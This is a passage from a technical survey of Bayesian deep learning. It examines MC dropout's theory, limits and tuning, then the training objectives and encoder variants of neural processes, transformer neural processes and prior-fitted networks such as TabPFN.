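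Other recent work adjusts the learned spread for a particular purpose. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers $\lambda$ to add weight noise, so that a language model tries more varied answers during reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) starts with networks trained with IVON and fits one scaling parameter per layer on validation data. This avoids repeated sampling at test time, but the calibration then depends on how closely the validation data resemble later inputs.

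## Using dropout at test time

A mean-field network has twice the parameters of an ordinary one and needs its own training procedure. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed MC dropout, which avoids both the extra parameters and the separate training because it works with any network already trained with dropout.

### Repeated passes and the noise term

During training, dropout multiplies the output of each unit by a mask, which is 0 with probability $p$ (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise. The masks change with every training example. Most software also divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$, which keeps the average signal the same. An ordinary network uses no masks at test time. MC dropout draws new ones, runs the same input through the network $T$ times and collects the outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. For regression, the estimated mean and variance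 are

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y_*] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2.$$

The spread between passes represents model uncertainty. The term $1/\tau$ is the noise variance, or data uncertainty, and many implementations leave it out. Suppose five passes give 2.1, 1.9, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The standard deviation of the passes is 0.26, but including the noise raises it to 0.56. A nominal 95% interval built from the spread alone would contain only about 64% of outcomes, even if everything else about the model were right.

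The derivation links $\tau$ to the weight decay $\lambda$ used in training:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda},$$

where $N$ is the number of training points and $1/l$ is the prior standard deviation of a weight. Gal and Ghahramani chose $\tau$ by its score on validation data and then set $\lambda$ from the formula. Someone who instead keeps $\lambda$ fixed while collecting ten times as much data has, according to the formula, raised the noise variance tenfold. A common alternative is to learn the noise through a second output, as in a deep ensemble.

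For classification, one averages the class probabilities from the $T$ passes. There is no separate noise term because the probabilities already express class overlap. To compute the NLL, one must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead makes the method look worse than it is.

### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure by showing that dropout training approximately maximises an ELBO. Their approximate posterior $q$ groups the weights leaving each unit. Each group takes its trained values $M$ with probability $1-p$ and is all zeros with probability $p$, and training adjusts only $M$.

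To estimate the ELBO's fit term, one can draw a single set of masks for each training example and compute the likelihood, which is what a dropout training step already does. For a Gaussian prior, the KL term comes to approximately $\tfrac12(1-p)\,l^2\|M\|^2$, plus terms that do not depend on $M$. Dividing minus the ELBO by $\tau N$ then gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \tfrac12\,(y_n - \hat y_n)^2 + \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M\|^2,$$

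which is the usual dropout loss with weight decay. Each pass at test time is then a draw from $q$. Gal and Ghahramani describe the underlying Bayesian model as a deep Gaussian process, a stack of GPs in which each one feeds the next.

The KL term is the weak point of the derivation because this $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, and the KL divergence from such a distribution to a Gaussian prior is infinite. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The divergence still grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, but the growing part does not involve $M$, so they drop it. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, later called the objective ill-defined for this reason. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proposes a prior that covers only the finite set of numbers a computer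 can represent, which makes the divergence finite and leaves training unchanged.

This repair does not change the shape of $q$. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions. The true function was not among them, so MC dropout gave it zero probability. A continuous posterior also gives zero probability to any single setting of the weights, but a Gaussian posterior covers the neighbourhood of the true weights and can widen or narrow with the evidence, whereas the dropout settings are always the trained weights with some replaced by zero, whatever the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore prefer to see MC dropout as a different model, with a prior that favours sparse networks and a mask distribution that stays fixed at its prior. *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) proposes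 a network that learns the distribution of its masks from data.

### A spread that more data need not shrink

With a fixed dropout rate, the spread between passes need not fall as observations accumulate, as a model with a single weight shows.

Let the data follow $y = 2x$ plus noise, and let the model predict $\hat y = m x z / 0.9$, where the mask $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Averaged over masks, the squared error at an input $x$ is

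$$x^2\left[(2-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}m^2\right] + \text{noise variance}.$$

The second term in the bracket is the penalty that the random masks add. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = 1.8$. The number of observations does not affect this result because it multiplies both terms. At $x = 3$, nine passes in ten return $3 \times 1.8 / 0.9 = 6$, the correct value, and one in ten returns 0. The mean is 5.4 and the standard deviation is $6\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 1.8$.

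In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior standard deviation of the slope falls with the square root of the number of observations. The table compares Bayesian linear regression with dropout when the noise and the prior both have variance 1 and the squared inputs average 1. The dropout column uses the exact solution for linear models in *Deep Insights*, including weight decay.

| Observations | Model uncertainty at $x=3$, Bayesian regression | Model uncertainty at $x=3$, MC dropout |
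|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.80 |

The dropout spread even rises slightly, because weight decay matters less as data accumulate and the trained weight grows towards 1.8.

Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected his formula for the trained weights and extended the analysis to a sum of $K$ masked weights. If the outputs average $\bar y$, the variance between passes is

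$$\frac{K p (1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

In a linear model, the variance of MC dropout predictions depends on the dropout rate, the number of weights and the magnitude of the output, but not on the number of observations or their noise. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a linear model with 500 weights on data with mean 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula for this variance gives 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. In larger nonlinear networks, the spread of the predictions also grew with the dropout rate and the magnitude of the output.

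A related result holds for any architecture. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating every example in a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training loss is an average over examples and copies do not alter it. The spread of the dropout distribution therefore does not measure how much evidence there is. The proof assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay, and it covers only exact copies. New and different observations can change the weights and hence the spread.

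A program can use the uncertainty from dropout at test time to decide what to try next. Gal and Ghahramani trained an agent to collect rewards in a small simulated world, choosing each action with one random pass through a dropout network. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent with a standard exploration rule needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, and Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the random moves it was still making.

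### Tuning or learning the rate

The usual reply is that the rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the objection for a fixed rate, where a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, at the expense of the fit. Their remedy is to learn the rate of each layer together with the weights. This requires a part of the KL term that ordinary dropout can ignore. For a layer with $K$ inputs, the loss per training point gains

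$$-\frac{K}{N}\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the dropout rate up, most strongly in wide layers. The term has less effect as $N$ grows, and the need to fit the data then pushes the rate down.

Gradient descent cannot pass through a mask that jumps between 0 and 1. Concrete dropout therefore uses a smooth substitute. It draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

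$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

then multiplies the unit by $1 - \tilde z$. With $p = 0.1$ and a temperature $t$ of 0.1, a draw of $u = 0.95$ gives $\tilde z = 0.999$ and removes the unit almost entirely, while $u = 0.5$ leaves it intact. Small changes in $p$ now change the output smoothly.

Gal and colleagues tested this on the line $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, model uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) extends the method to convolutional networks and describes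 the learned rates as independent of their starting values.

Learning the dropout rate makes the spread respond to the amount of data, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the one-weight example, matching Bayesian regression requires a rate of about $1/(4n)$ for large $n$, or 0.0025 with 100 observations. The variational objective in *Deep Insights* gives a rate of about 0.27 after one typical observation and about $10^{-8}$ after ten. After ten, the model uncertainty at $x = 3$ is below 0.001, when it should be 0.90. A single weight is an extreme case because dropping it loses the whole prediction. Learned rates stay much higher in wide networks. Still, Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

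Choosing the dropout rate by its ELBO can also give the wrong rate in large networks. *Deep Insights* compares rates in a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. With $\tau$ set to 20 or 50, rates with a higher ELBO also had a better test log-likelihood. With $\tau = 10$, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. The chapter suggests several explanations, including that the prior outweighs the data when the model is large. The mismatch disappeared with 50 million training points, which supports this explanation.

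The simplest safeguard is to choose the dropout rate with the lowest NLL on validation data. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests the same for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers instead of removing them. This tuning adjusts the total uncertainty to data like the validation set, but it does not ensure that uncertainty rises for the right inputs under distribution shift.

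### The strong-baseline result

*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) showed how much tuning can change a comparison. Several papers had claimed to beat MC dropout on the UCI regression datasets, a standard set of small tables of measurements. Their own networks were trained until the loss stopped improving, but their dropout scores were copied from an earlier experiment with limited training time.

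Mukhoti and colleagues trained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes through the data and chose the dropout rate and $\tau$ on a validation set. On the energy-efficiency dataset, longer training alone reduced the typical prediction error from 1.66 to 1.08, and tuning reduced it by about as much again, to 0.54. This matched the best-known competing method, a network with matrix Gaussian posteriors. By log-likelihood, MC dropout was the best method on three of the nine datasets.

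Mukhoti and colleagues describe MC dropout as second only to one other method on the remaining six datasets, but in their own table a different rival also scored higher on four of the six. They took the rivals' scores from the original papers, and one of the three researchers had introduced MC dropout. The result establishes that the earlier claims of superiority rested on undertrained baselines. It does not bear on distribution shift, because the benchmark splits each dataset at random into training and test points.

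### Placement, passes and batch normalisation

**Where to put dropout.** Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks, including the one they used to classify handwritten digits, apply it only near the output. The earlier layers then have fixed weights and contribute no model uncertainty. Dropout just before the last linear layer also ties the spread closely to the size of the output, so a prediction of 100 gets wider error bars than a prediction of 1 for no good reason. Verdoja and Kyrki recommend using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

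They also found that, on noisy data with a constant average, a network with a bias in its last layer set its weights to zero and stored the average in the bias. Every pass then gave the same answer, which makes this failure easy to recognise. Dropping inputs causes other difficulties, including the limit on error bars described in the previous section. In Gal and colleagues' experiments on the UCI datasets, the learned dropout rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero.

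Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of 0.5 for handwritten digits, 0.1 or 0.2 for wide regression networks, and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with only 50 hidden units. *Deep Insights* likewise advises higher rates for larger models. The effect of the rate on the spread of predictions is not entirely predictable. Verdoja and Kyrki saw a clear increase in spread between rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost the same uncertainty. If a paper reports only one rate and doesn't explain how it was chosen, readers can't tell whether another rate would have reversed its conclusion.

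Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. In the one-weight example, there is a 35% chance that ten passes never drop the weight, in which case the measured spread is zero. Large networks average over many masks and behave more smoothly, but the standard deviation estimated from ten roughly Gaussian outputs still typically has an error of over 20%. To check whether the number of passes is enough, one can repeat the procedure with new masks and see whether the ranking of uncertain inputs changes.

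Batch-normalisation layers use minibatch statistics in training and stored averages at test time. In common software, one setting puts both dropout and batch normalisation into training mode. A user who changes it for the whole network gets random dropout masks, but also predictions that depend on the other inputs in the batch. Under distribution shift this can improve accuracy, because the network rescales its activations to suit the shifted data, and a reader may wrongly credit dropout. A user can detect the error by setting the dropout rate to zero and predicting the same input in two different batches, which should give identical results.

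MC dropout adds no computation to training, but prediction with $T$ forward passes takes $T$ times the computation of a single pass. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so prediction need not take longer if the hardware has enough capacity. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run only once per input.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network fitted by a near-exact sampling method. Each method learned a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. The error bars of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network widened in the gap and beyond the edges of the data. For each amount of data, MC dropout's error bars were about equally wide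 everywhere. On a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training region, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its predicted variance was the same there as outside.

The dropout rate was 0.15 throughout, so the experiment does not test learned rates or rates tuned for each dataset. The dropout network also used ReLU units, whereas the sampled network used tanh. Still, one unlucky setting is unlikely to explain the result, since the flat error bars appeared with four different random starts. Grefsrud and colleagues also observed unfounded certainty far from the training data. In Gal and Ghahramani's original experiment, however, when they extrapolated carbon dioxide measurements, the spread of a ReLU network's predictions grew with distance from the data, though that of a tanh network stayed bounded. If the spread follows the size of the output, as Verdoja and Kyrki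 found, a ReLU network can appear cautious merely because its predictions are growing.

Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks from several random initializations and got error bars more like the Bayesian ones. The networks' predictions differed most where data were scarce. The match was even closer when they trained the networks without dropout and applied dropout only at test time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the different initializations, which a deep ensemble also provides for a similar amount of computation.

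Results on image benchmarks are less consistent. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compared their own method, a single network without random passes, with ten established ones, including MC dropout. Their method had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, while the other ten ranged from 0.044 to 0.102. But Shen and colleagues had measured an ECE of 0.008 for MC dropout on the same dataset. Such a large gap between two evaluations of MC dropout suggests differences in network, training and tuning, the problem that Mukhoti and colleagues had found in regression.

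## Training a neural process

Unlike a variational Bayesian network or MC dropout, a trained neural process makes predictions for a new dataset in a single forward pass, without changing its weights. The meaning of its error bars depends on the source of the training tasks and the training objective, and papers differ on both.

### One step without a latent variable

The simplest version is the conditional neural process (CNP), from *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018). Take the family of noisy sine waves with random heights and phases. Each training step draws a new sine wave, observes it at a few inputs and chooses at random how many of these points go into the context set. An encoder network $h$ turns each context pair into a list of numbers, 128 of them in the original curve-fitting experiment. The CNP averages the lists into a summary $r$, and a decoder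 network $g$ combines $r$ with a target input $x_t$ to give a mean and a standard deviation:

$$r_i = h(x_i, y_i), \qquad r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i, \qquad (\mu_t, \sigma_t) = g(x_t, r).$$

The loss is the NLL of the target outputs,

$$\sum_t \left[\log\sigma_t + \frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \tfrac12\log 2\pi\right].$$

Backpropagation adjusts $h$ and $g$ together, and the next training step uses a different sine wave. Because $r$ is an average, the context points can come in any order and number, and a new observation only requires updating $r$. The running time for $n$ context points and $m$ target points grows with $n+m$.

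The loss trains the error bars as well as the means. If a prediction misses by 0.2, the loss at that point is 0.62 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, −0.19 for 0.2 and 0.31 for 0.5, so the best $\sigma_t$ is the typical size of the miss. Across thousands of tasks, many curves pass close to the same context points and then diverge. Where the standard deviation is 0.5 across the curves and 0.1 for the noise, the best $\sigma_t$ is 0.51. This number combines model and data uncertainty, and a CNP cannot separate them.

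The learned prior is easiest to see with images. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues treated each MNIST digit as a function from pixel position to brightness. Given one black pixel at the edge, which gives almost no information about the digit, the CNP predicted the average of all the digits.

The training loss included the context points as well as the unseen ones. When the data are noisy, this rewards the network for copying the exact labels it has already seen. The error bar at a context input can then shrink below the noise, even though a new measurement there would still be noisy. A calibration test should therefore leave out the context points.

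A CNP also gives each target its own independent distribution. Suppose we average the curve over 100 points in the gap, where model uncertainty gives each point a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors are perfectly correlated. The average then also has a standard deviation of 0.5, but treating the predictions as independent gives 0.05. *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2020) measures how ignoring correlations affects log-likelihood on curves from a Gaussian process. The exact posterior had a log-likelihood of 1.22, which fell to −0.84 without the correlations between targets. A convolutional CNP reached −0.88, so it had learned nearly the best predictions that independent Gaussians allow.

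A CNP's predictions for different context sets are also not guaranteed to follow from one prior by Bayes' rule. Predicting two outputs at once can give a different joint distribution from predicting one, adding it to the context and then predicting the other. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) notes that this inconsistency has been known since the first papers, but that earlier work had not measured or bounded it.

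### Adding a global latent variable

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo et al.), which gave the family its name, uses the summary $r$ to set the mean and variance of a Gaussian latent variable $z$. The decoder receives a draw of $z$ instead of $r$. All targets share this draw, whereas a local latent variable is drawn separately for each point. Each draw of $z$ therefore gives a whole curve, and repeated draws give several curves that fit the context. Averaging over $z$ also allows predictive distributions with more than one peak.

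Training now needs the probability of the targets averaged over $z$, and the ELBO again replaces an integral that is hard to compute. Let $C$ be the context set and $T$ the target set. For a model with one prior $p(z)$ and one decoder,

$$\log p(y_T \mid x_T, C) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid C, T)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C,T)\,\|\,p(z\mid C)\big).$$

The encoder supplies $q(z \mid C, T)$, its distribution for $z$ after reading the context and the targets. But $p(z \mid C)$ is the exact posterior given the context alone, which is as intractable as the posterior over the weights of a Bayesian network. Garnelo and colleagues made an approximation at this point. They used the encoder again, on the context only, and put $q(z \mid C)$ in place of $p(z \mid C)$:

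$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NP}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid C,T)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C,T)\,\|\,q(z\mid C)\big).$$

A training step therefore runs the encoder twice, draws $z$ from the distribution conditioned on the target outputs, decodes it, scores the targets, and subtracts the KL term. Jha and colleagues note that implementations usually draw a single $z$ per step. At test time the target outputs are unavailable, so the model draws $z$ from $q(z \mid C)$, which the KL term has trained to resemble the distribution conditioned on those outputs.

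Researchers disagree on how serious the substitution is. Volpp, Flürenbrock and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Context Aggregation for Neural Processes*, point out that the result is no longer a proper ELBO, and Wang, Federici and van Hoof (2025), in *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization*, call it an invalid objective with no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum of the likelihood they want to maximise. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues interpret the objective more leniently. If $q(z \mid C)$ is defined as the prior for a task with context $C$, then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NP}}$ equals the log-likelihood of the model's test-time predictions minus a KL divergence, so it is a lower bound on that log-likelihood. Under this definition there is no longer a single Bayesian model, since nothing forces the priors for different context sets to agree with each other.

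### Repairs to the encoder

The plain neural process often makes poor predictions at the context points it conditions on. Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Neural Processes*, found inaccurate means and overly wide error bars at these points. They suspected that the cause was the step that averages the context points into a summary vector, because it gives every point the same weight for every prediction. Lengthening the vector helped only up to a point, after which training became too slow.

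*Attentive Neural Processes* addresses underfitting with cross-attention, which computes a separate summary for each target, $r(x_t) = \sum_i w_i(x_t)\,r_i$, with more weight on relevant context points. In the simplest form, the weights depend on distance. For context inputs at 0, 1 and 3 and a target at 0.1, weights proportional to $e^{-|x_t - x_i|}$ are 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04, whereas averaging gives each point a third. This fixed rule still underfitted. Learning the similarity measure gave accurate means at nearly all context points, and using several attention mechanisms in parallel made the curves smoother. The attentive neural process reached a lower error at the context points than a plain neural process with a long summary, in a tenth of the training time. Full attention makes prediction slower because it needs about $n(n+m)$ comparisons for $n$ context points and $m$ targets.

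Inputs that move cause a different failure. A network that learned from curves between −2 and 2 has no reason to treat the same pattern at 10 in the same way. A convolutional CNP builds this in by turning the context set into two functions on a grid,

$$\text{density}(x) = \sum_i \psi(x - x_i), \qquad \text{data}(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\psi(x - x_i),$$

where $\psi$ is a bell-shaped bump. The density distinguishes an observed value of zero from a place with no observations. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations everywhere, then turns these functions into means and variances, so shifting all the inputs shifts the predictions by the same amount. This is right only if the process behaves alike everywhere. Rainfall on a plain and in the mountains may not, unless the model also receives the elevation.

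The grid can also have a latent variable at each position, and a second convolutional network turns these variables into a coherent curve. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues call this model the convolutional neural process (ConvNP).

Volpp and colleagues changed the pooling instead. In some tasks one observation says far more than another. If every function in the family is a line through the origin, a point at $x = 0$ says nothing about the slope, while one at $x = 1$ nearly settles it. Their Bayesian aggregation treats each encoding $r_i$ as a noisy measurement of $z$, with a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ that the encoder also predicts. From a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, each component of $z$ gets

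$$\sigma_z^2 = \Big[\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \mu_z = \mu_0 + \sigma_z^2 \sum_i \frac{r_i - \mu_0}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

With a standard normal prior, an encoding of 1 with variance 0.1 and an encoding of −1 with variance 10, Bayesian aggregation gives a mean of 0.89 and a variance of 0.09, while averaging the encodings gives 0. Bayesian aggregation reduces to plain averaging when the prior is flat and the variances are equal. Volpp and colleagues report consistent gains over plain averaging with almost no extra computation. The method also works without sampling, by passing $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z^2$ directly to the decoder.

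With this formula, $\sigma_z^2$ always falls as context points are added, whereas the spread of MC dropout with a fixed rate may not. But *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes* (2023) notes that the formula weights each point independently of the others. Context points that contradict each other, as they might in a task from an unfamiliar family, therefore narrow the distribution of $z$ just as much as points that agree.

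Young (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* that such differences between encoders are partly due to limits on what each can represent. A CNP can represent only functions of finitely many averages over the context. Attention adds methods such as kernel smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of nearby outputs. Attentive and convolutional versions can each represent functions that the other cannot. A latent variable of fixed size makes samples coherent but does not remove the encoder's limits. To match the posterior of a Gaussian process, the latent variable has to grow with the context set.

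### Scoring the predictions directly

Latent versions can also do without the ELBO. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues draw $L$ values of $z$ from $q(z \mid C)$, as at test time, and maximise the log of the average probability given to the targets:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{ML}} = \log\Big[\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t, z_l)\Big], \qquad z_l \sim q(z\mid C).$$

Training used between 16 and 32 draws of $z$. With only one draw, the objective pushes the model to make $z$ deterministic. Suppose the context leaves two curves equally likely, and each draw of $z$ picks one. The targets have log-likelihood 0 under the right curve and −10 under the wrong one. A deterministic model that covers both curves with wide error bars scores −2. With one draw, the random model scores −5 on average, so training favors the deterministic model. The random model averages about −2.8 with two draws and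 about −1.3 with four, which is better than the deterministic model. Its exact log-likelihood is −0.69.

For attentive neural processes, using the direct objective instead of the ELBO-style one raised the log-likelihood from −0.96 to −0.73 on curves from one Gaussian process and from −1.37 to −1.14 on another, but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.09 on sawtooth waves. The differences were small on three of four image collections, and the ELBO-style objective did clearly better on the fourth. For the ConvNP, the direct objective scored much higher, with 2.11 against 0.99 on MNIST. The ConvNP's latent variable has a component at every grid point, so the KL term grows as the grid gets finer, and the balance between the ELBO's terms depends on an arbitrary choice of grid resolution. All these scores are lower bounds on the log-likelihood and can be loose.

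Wang and colleagues compared training objectives on the same plain architecture. Their own method draws several values of $z$ and gives more weight to those that predict the targets well. The table gives log-likelihoods (higher is better) on curves from three kinds of Gaussian process.

| Training | Matérn kernel | Squared-exponential kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, ELBO-style | −0.225 | −0.183 | −0.611 |
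| No latent variable (CNP) | 0.295 | 0.463 | −0.533 |
| Latent, direct likelihood | 0.303 | 0.439 | −0.547 |
| Latent, weighted draws | 0.305 | 0.493 | −0.532 |
| True Gaussian process | 0.821 | 1.18 | 0.833 |

The ELBO-style objective comes last in every column, behind even a model with no latent variable. The differences among the other three are small, often within the variation between runs, and all three are far from the true process. So when a paper finds that a neural process does worse than MC dropout, the reason may be the training objective more than the architecture. Le, Kim and colleagues (2018) had already found in *Empirical Evaluation of Neural Process Objectives* that some objectives and model specifications clearly outperform others.

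*Rényi Neural Processes* (2024) attributes the underfitting to the KL term. When $q(z \mid C)$ is a poor approximation of the true conditional prior, the term pulls the better-informed distribution towards it. The paper proposes replacing the KL divergence with a different divergence and leaving the network unchanged. In the ELBO's favour, Rochussen and Fortuin, whose model uses the network's weights as its latent variable, show that with unlimited data the exact ELBO rewards both good predictions and an accurate posterior for $z$. An accurate posterior may not be needed for prediction alone, but it matters if the spread of $z$ is used to measure model uncertainty.

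### When the decoder ignores the latent variable

A latent neural process can give reasonable error bars while $z$ contributes nothing to them. The decoder can output a wide $\sigma_t$ in the gap instead of producing different curves for different $z$, and in the attentive version a separate path carries the context directly to the decoder. Training on the ELBO then favours ignoring $z$, because any information $z$ carries about the targets adds to the KL term. In Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues' experiments, the attentive model trained with the ELBO-style objective produced the same curve for every $z$, and all its uncertainty was in $\sigma_t$. Training with the direct objective and many draws of $z$ largely prevented this.

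This resembles posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, models that compress each data point into a latent variable and reconstruct it. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines the collapse as a state in which the posterior equals the prior for every input, and *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) gives a KL term close to zero as the usual sign. In a neural process, a KL term near zero does not always indicate collapse. If the context holds 100 points of a simple curve, the targets add almost no information, so the two encoder distributions should nearly coincide. A KL term near zero is suspicious when the context holds only one or two points.

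Wang and colleagues instead measure the total variance of $q(z \mid C)$ and call a value close to zero prior collapse. With their method, the prior collapsed on MNIST but not on three more varied image collections, a difference they attribute to the simplicity of the digits. A weakness of this measure is that the scale of $z$ is arbitrary. Dividing $z$ by 100 and multiplying the decoder's first-layer weights for $z$ by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the variance 10,000 times smaller.

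Checking the outputs is safer. One check is to fix a small context set, draw 50 values of $z$, and compare the variance of the resulting means with the total predictive variance. If the means have a standard deviation of 0.01 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, $z$ accounts for 0.04% of the variance. Another check is to feed the decoder a $z$ from a different task. If the NLL on the targets hardly changes, the decoder is not using $z$.

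A collapsed model is in effect a CNP, so its predictive distribution can still be well calibrated at single points. However, the spread over $z$ does not measure model uncertainty, and the samples are useless for questions about several outputs together.

### Autoregressive sampling and transformers

One can get correlated outputs without $z$. In autoregressive sampling, the model predicts one target, draws a value, adds it to the context and moves on to the next, so the joint probability is

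$$p(y_{1:m} \mid x_{1:m}, C) = \prod_{t=1}^m p\big(y_t \mid x_t,\, C \cup \{(x_s, y_s)\}_{s<t}\big).$$

If the first draw in the gap is 0.7, the prediction next to it will be close to 0.7, so the samples form connected curves. Sampling this way takes $m$ passes instead of one. The result can also depend on the order of the targets, because the predictions need not be consistent with a single prior.

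Transformer neural processes (TNPs) turn each context pair and each target input into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention passes information among the context tokens and from them to the target tokens. According to Young, $L$ such layers can capture chains of $L$ interactions between context points. The diagonal version predicts each target separately, like a CNP, while an autoregressive version models them jointly. *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes* (2025) describes TNPs as the recent leaders among neural processes in accuracy and calibration. TNPs have no latent variable and train directly on the likelihood, so latent collapse does not arise.

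The most computationally demanding step in a transformer neural process (TNP) is self-attention among the context points, which takes a million comparisons per layer for 1,000 points and a hundred million for 10,000. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) notes that a standard TNP must repeat this work whenever an observation arrives, which makes it poorly suited to streaming data, whereas a CNP only updates an average. The translation-equivariant TNP, tested in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), leaves absolute input locations out of its tokens, so shifting all the inputs shifts its predictions by the same amount, as in a convolutional CNP. Neural processes have also grown, and the same paper's baseline CNP for one-dimensional curves has 31 million parameters.

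### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network uses nearly the same training step as a diagonal TNP, but all its tasks are synthetic. The designer defines the prior by writing a program that generates random datasets. The network, a transformer, receives part of each dataset with labels and predicts the labels of the rest. With enough capacity and training, its output for a real dataset approaches the Bayesian predictive distribution under that prior, without HMC or an ELBO.

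TabPFN, from Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues, applies this to tables. Its generator draws random networks of cause and effect between columns and uses them to fill in the rows. To classify new rows of a real table, a user passes in the labelled rows as the context set, and the network outputs class probabilities for the new rows. The first version, from 2022, was meant for up to 1,000 training rows and 100 columns. The second, published in January 2025, extended this to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, extended it to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. For regression, the network divides the range of target values into many narrow bins and gives each a probability, so the predictive distribution can be lopsided or have several peaks.

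Training on synthetic tables lets someone with only one small table use a neural process, where otherwise they could only fit a Bayesian neural network, a network with MC dropout or an ensemble. The uncertainty is then about which of the generator's datasets the table resembles. If the table has a structure that the generator never produces, the task comes from an unfamiliar family, even if training used millions of synthetic tables.

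### Making tasks from one dataset

The other way to get tasks is to split an existing dataset. The model learns its prior from how the tasks differ, so the result depends on whether the pieces come from different functions.

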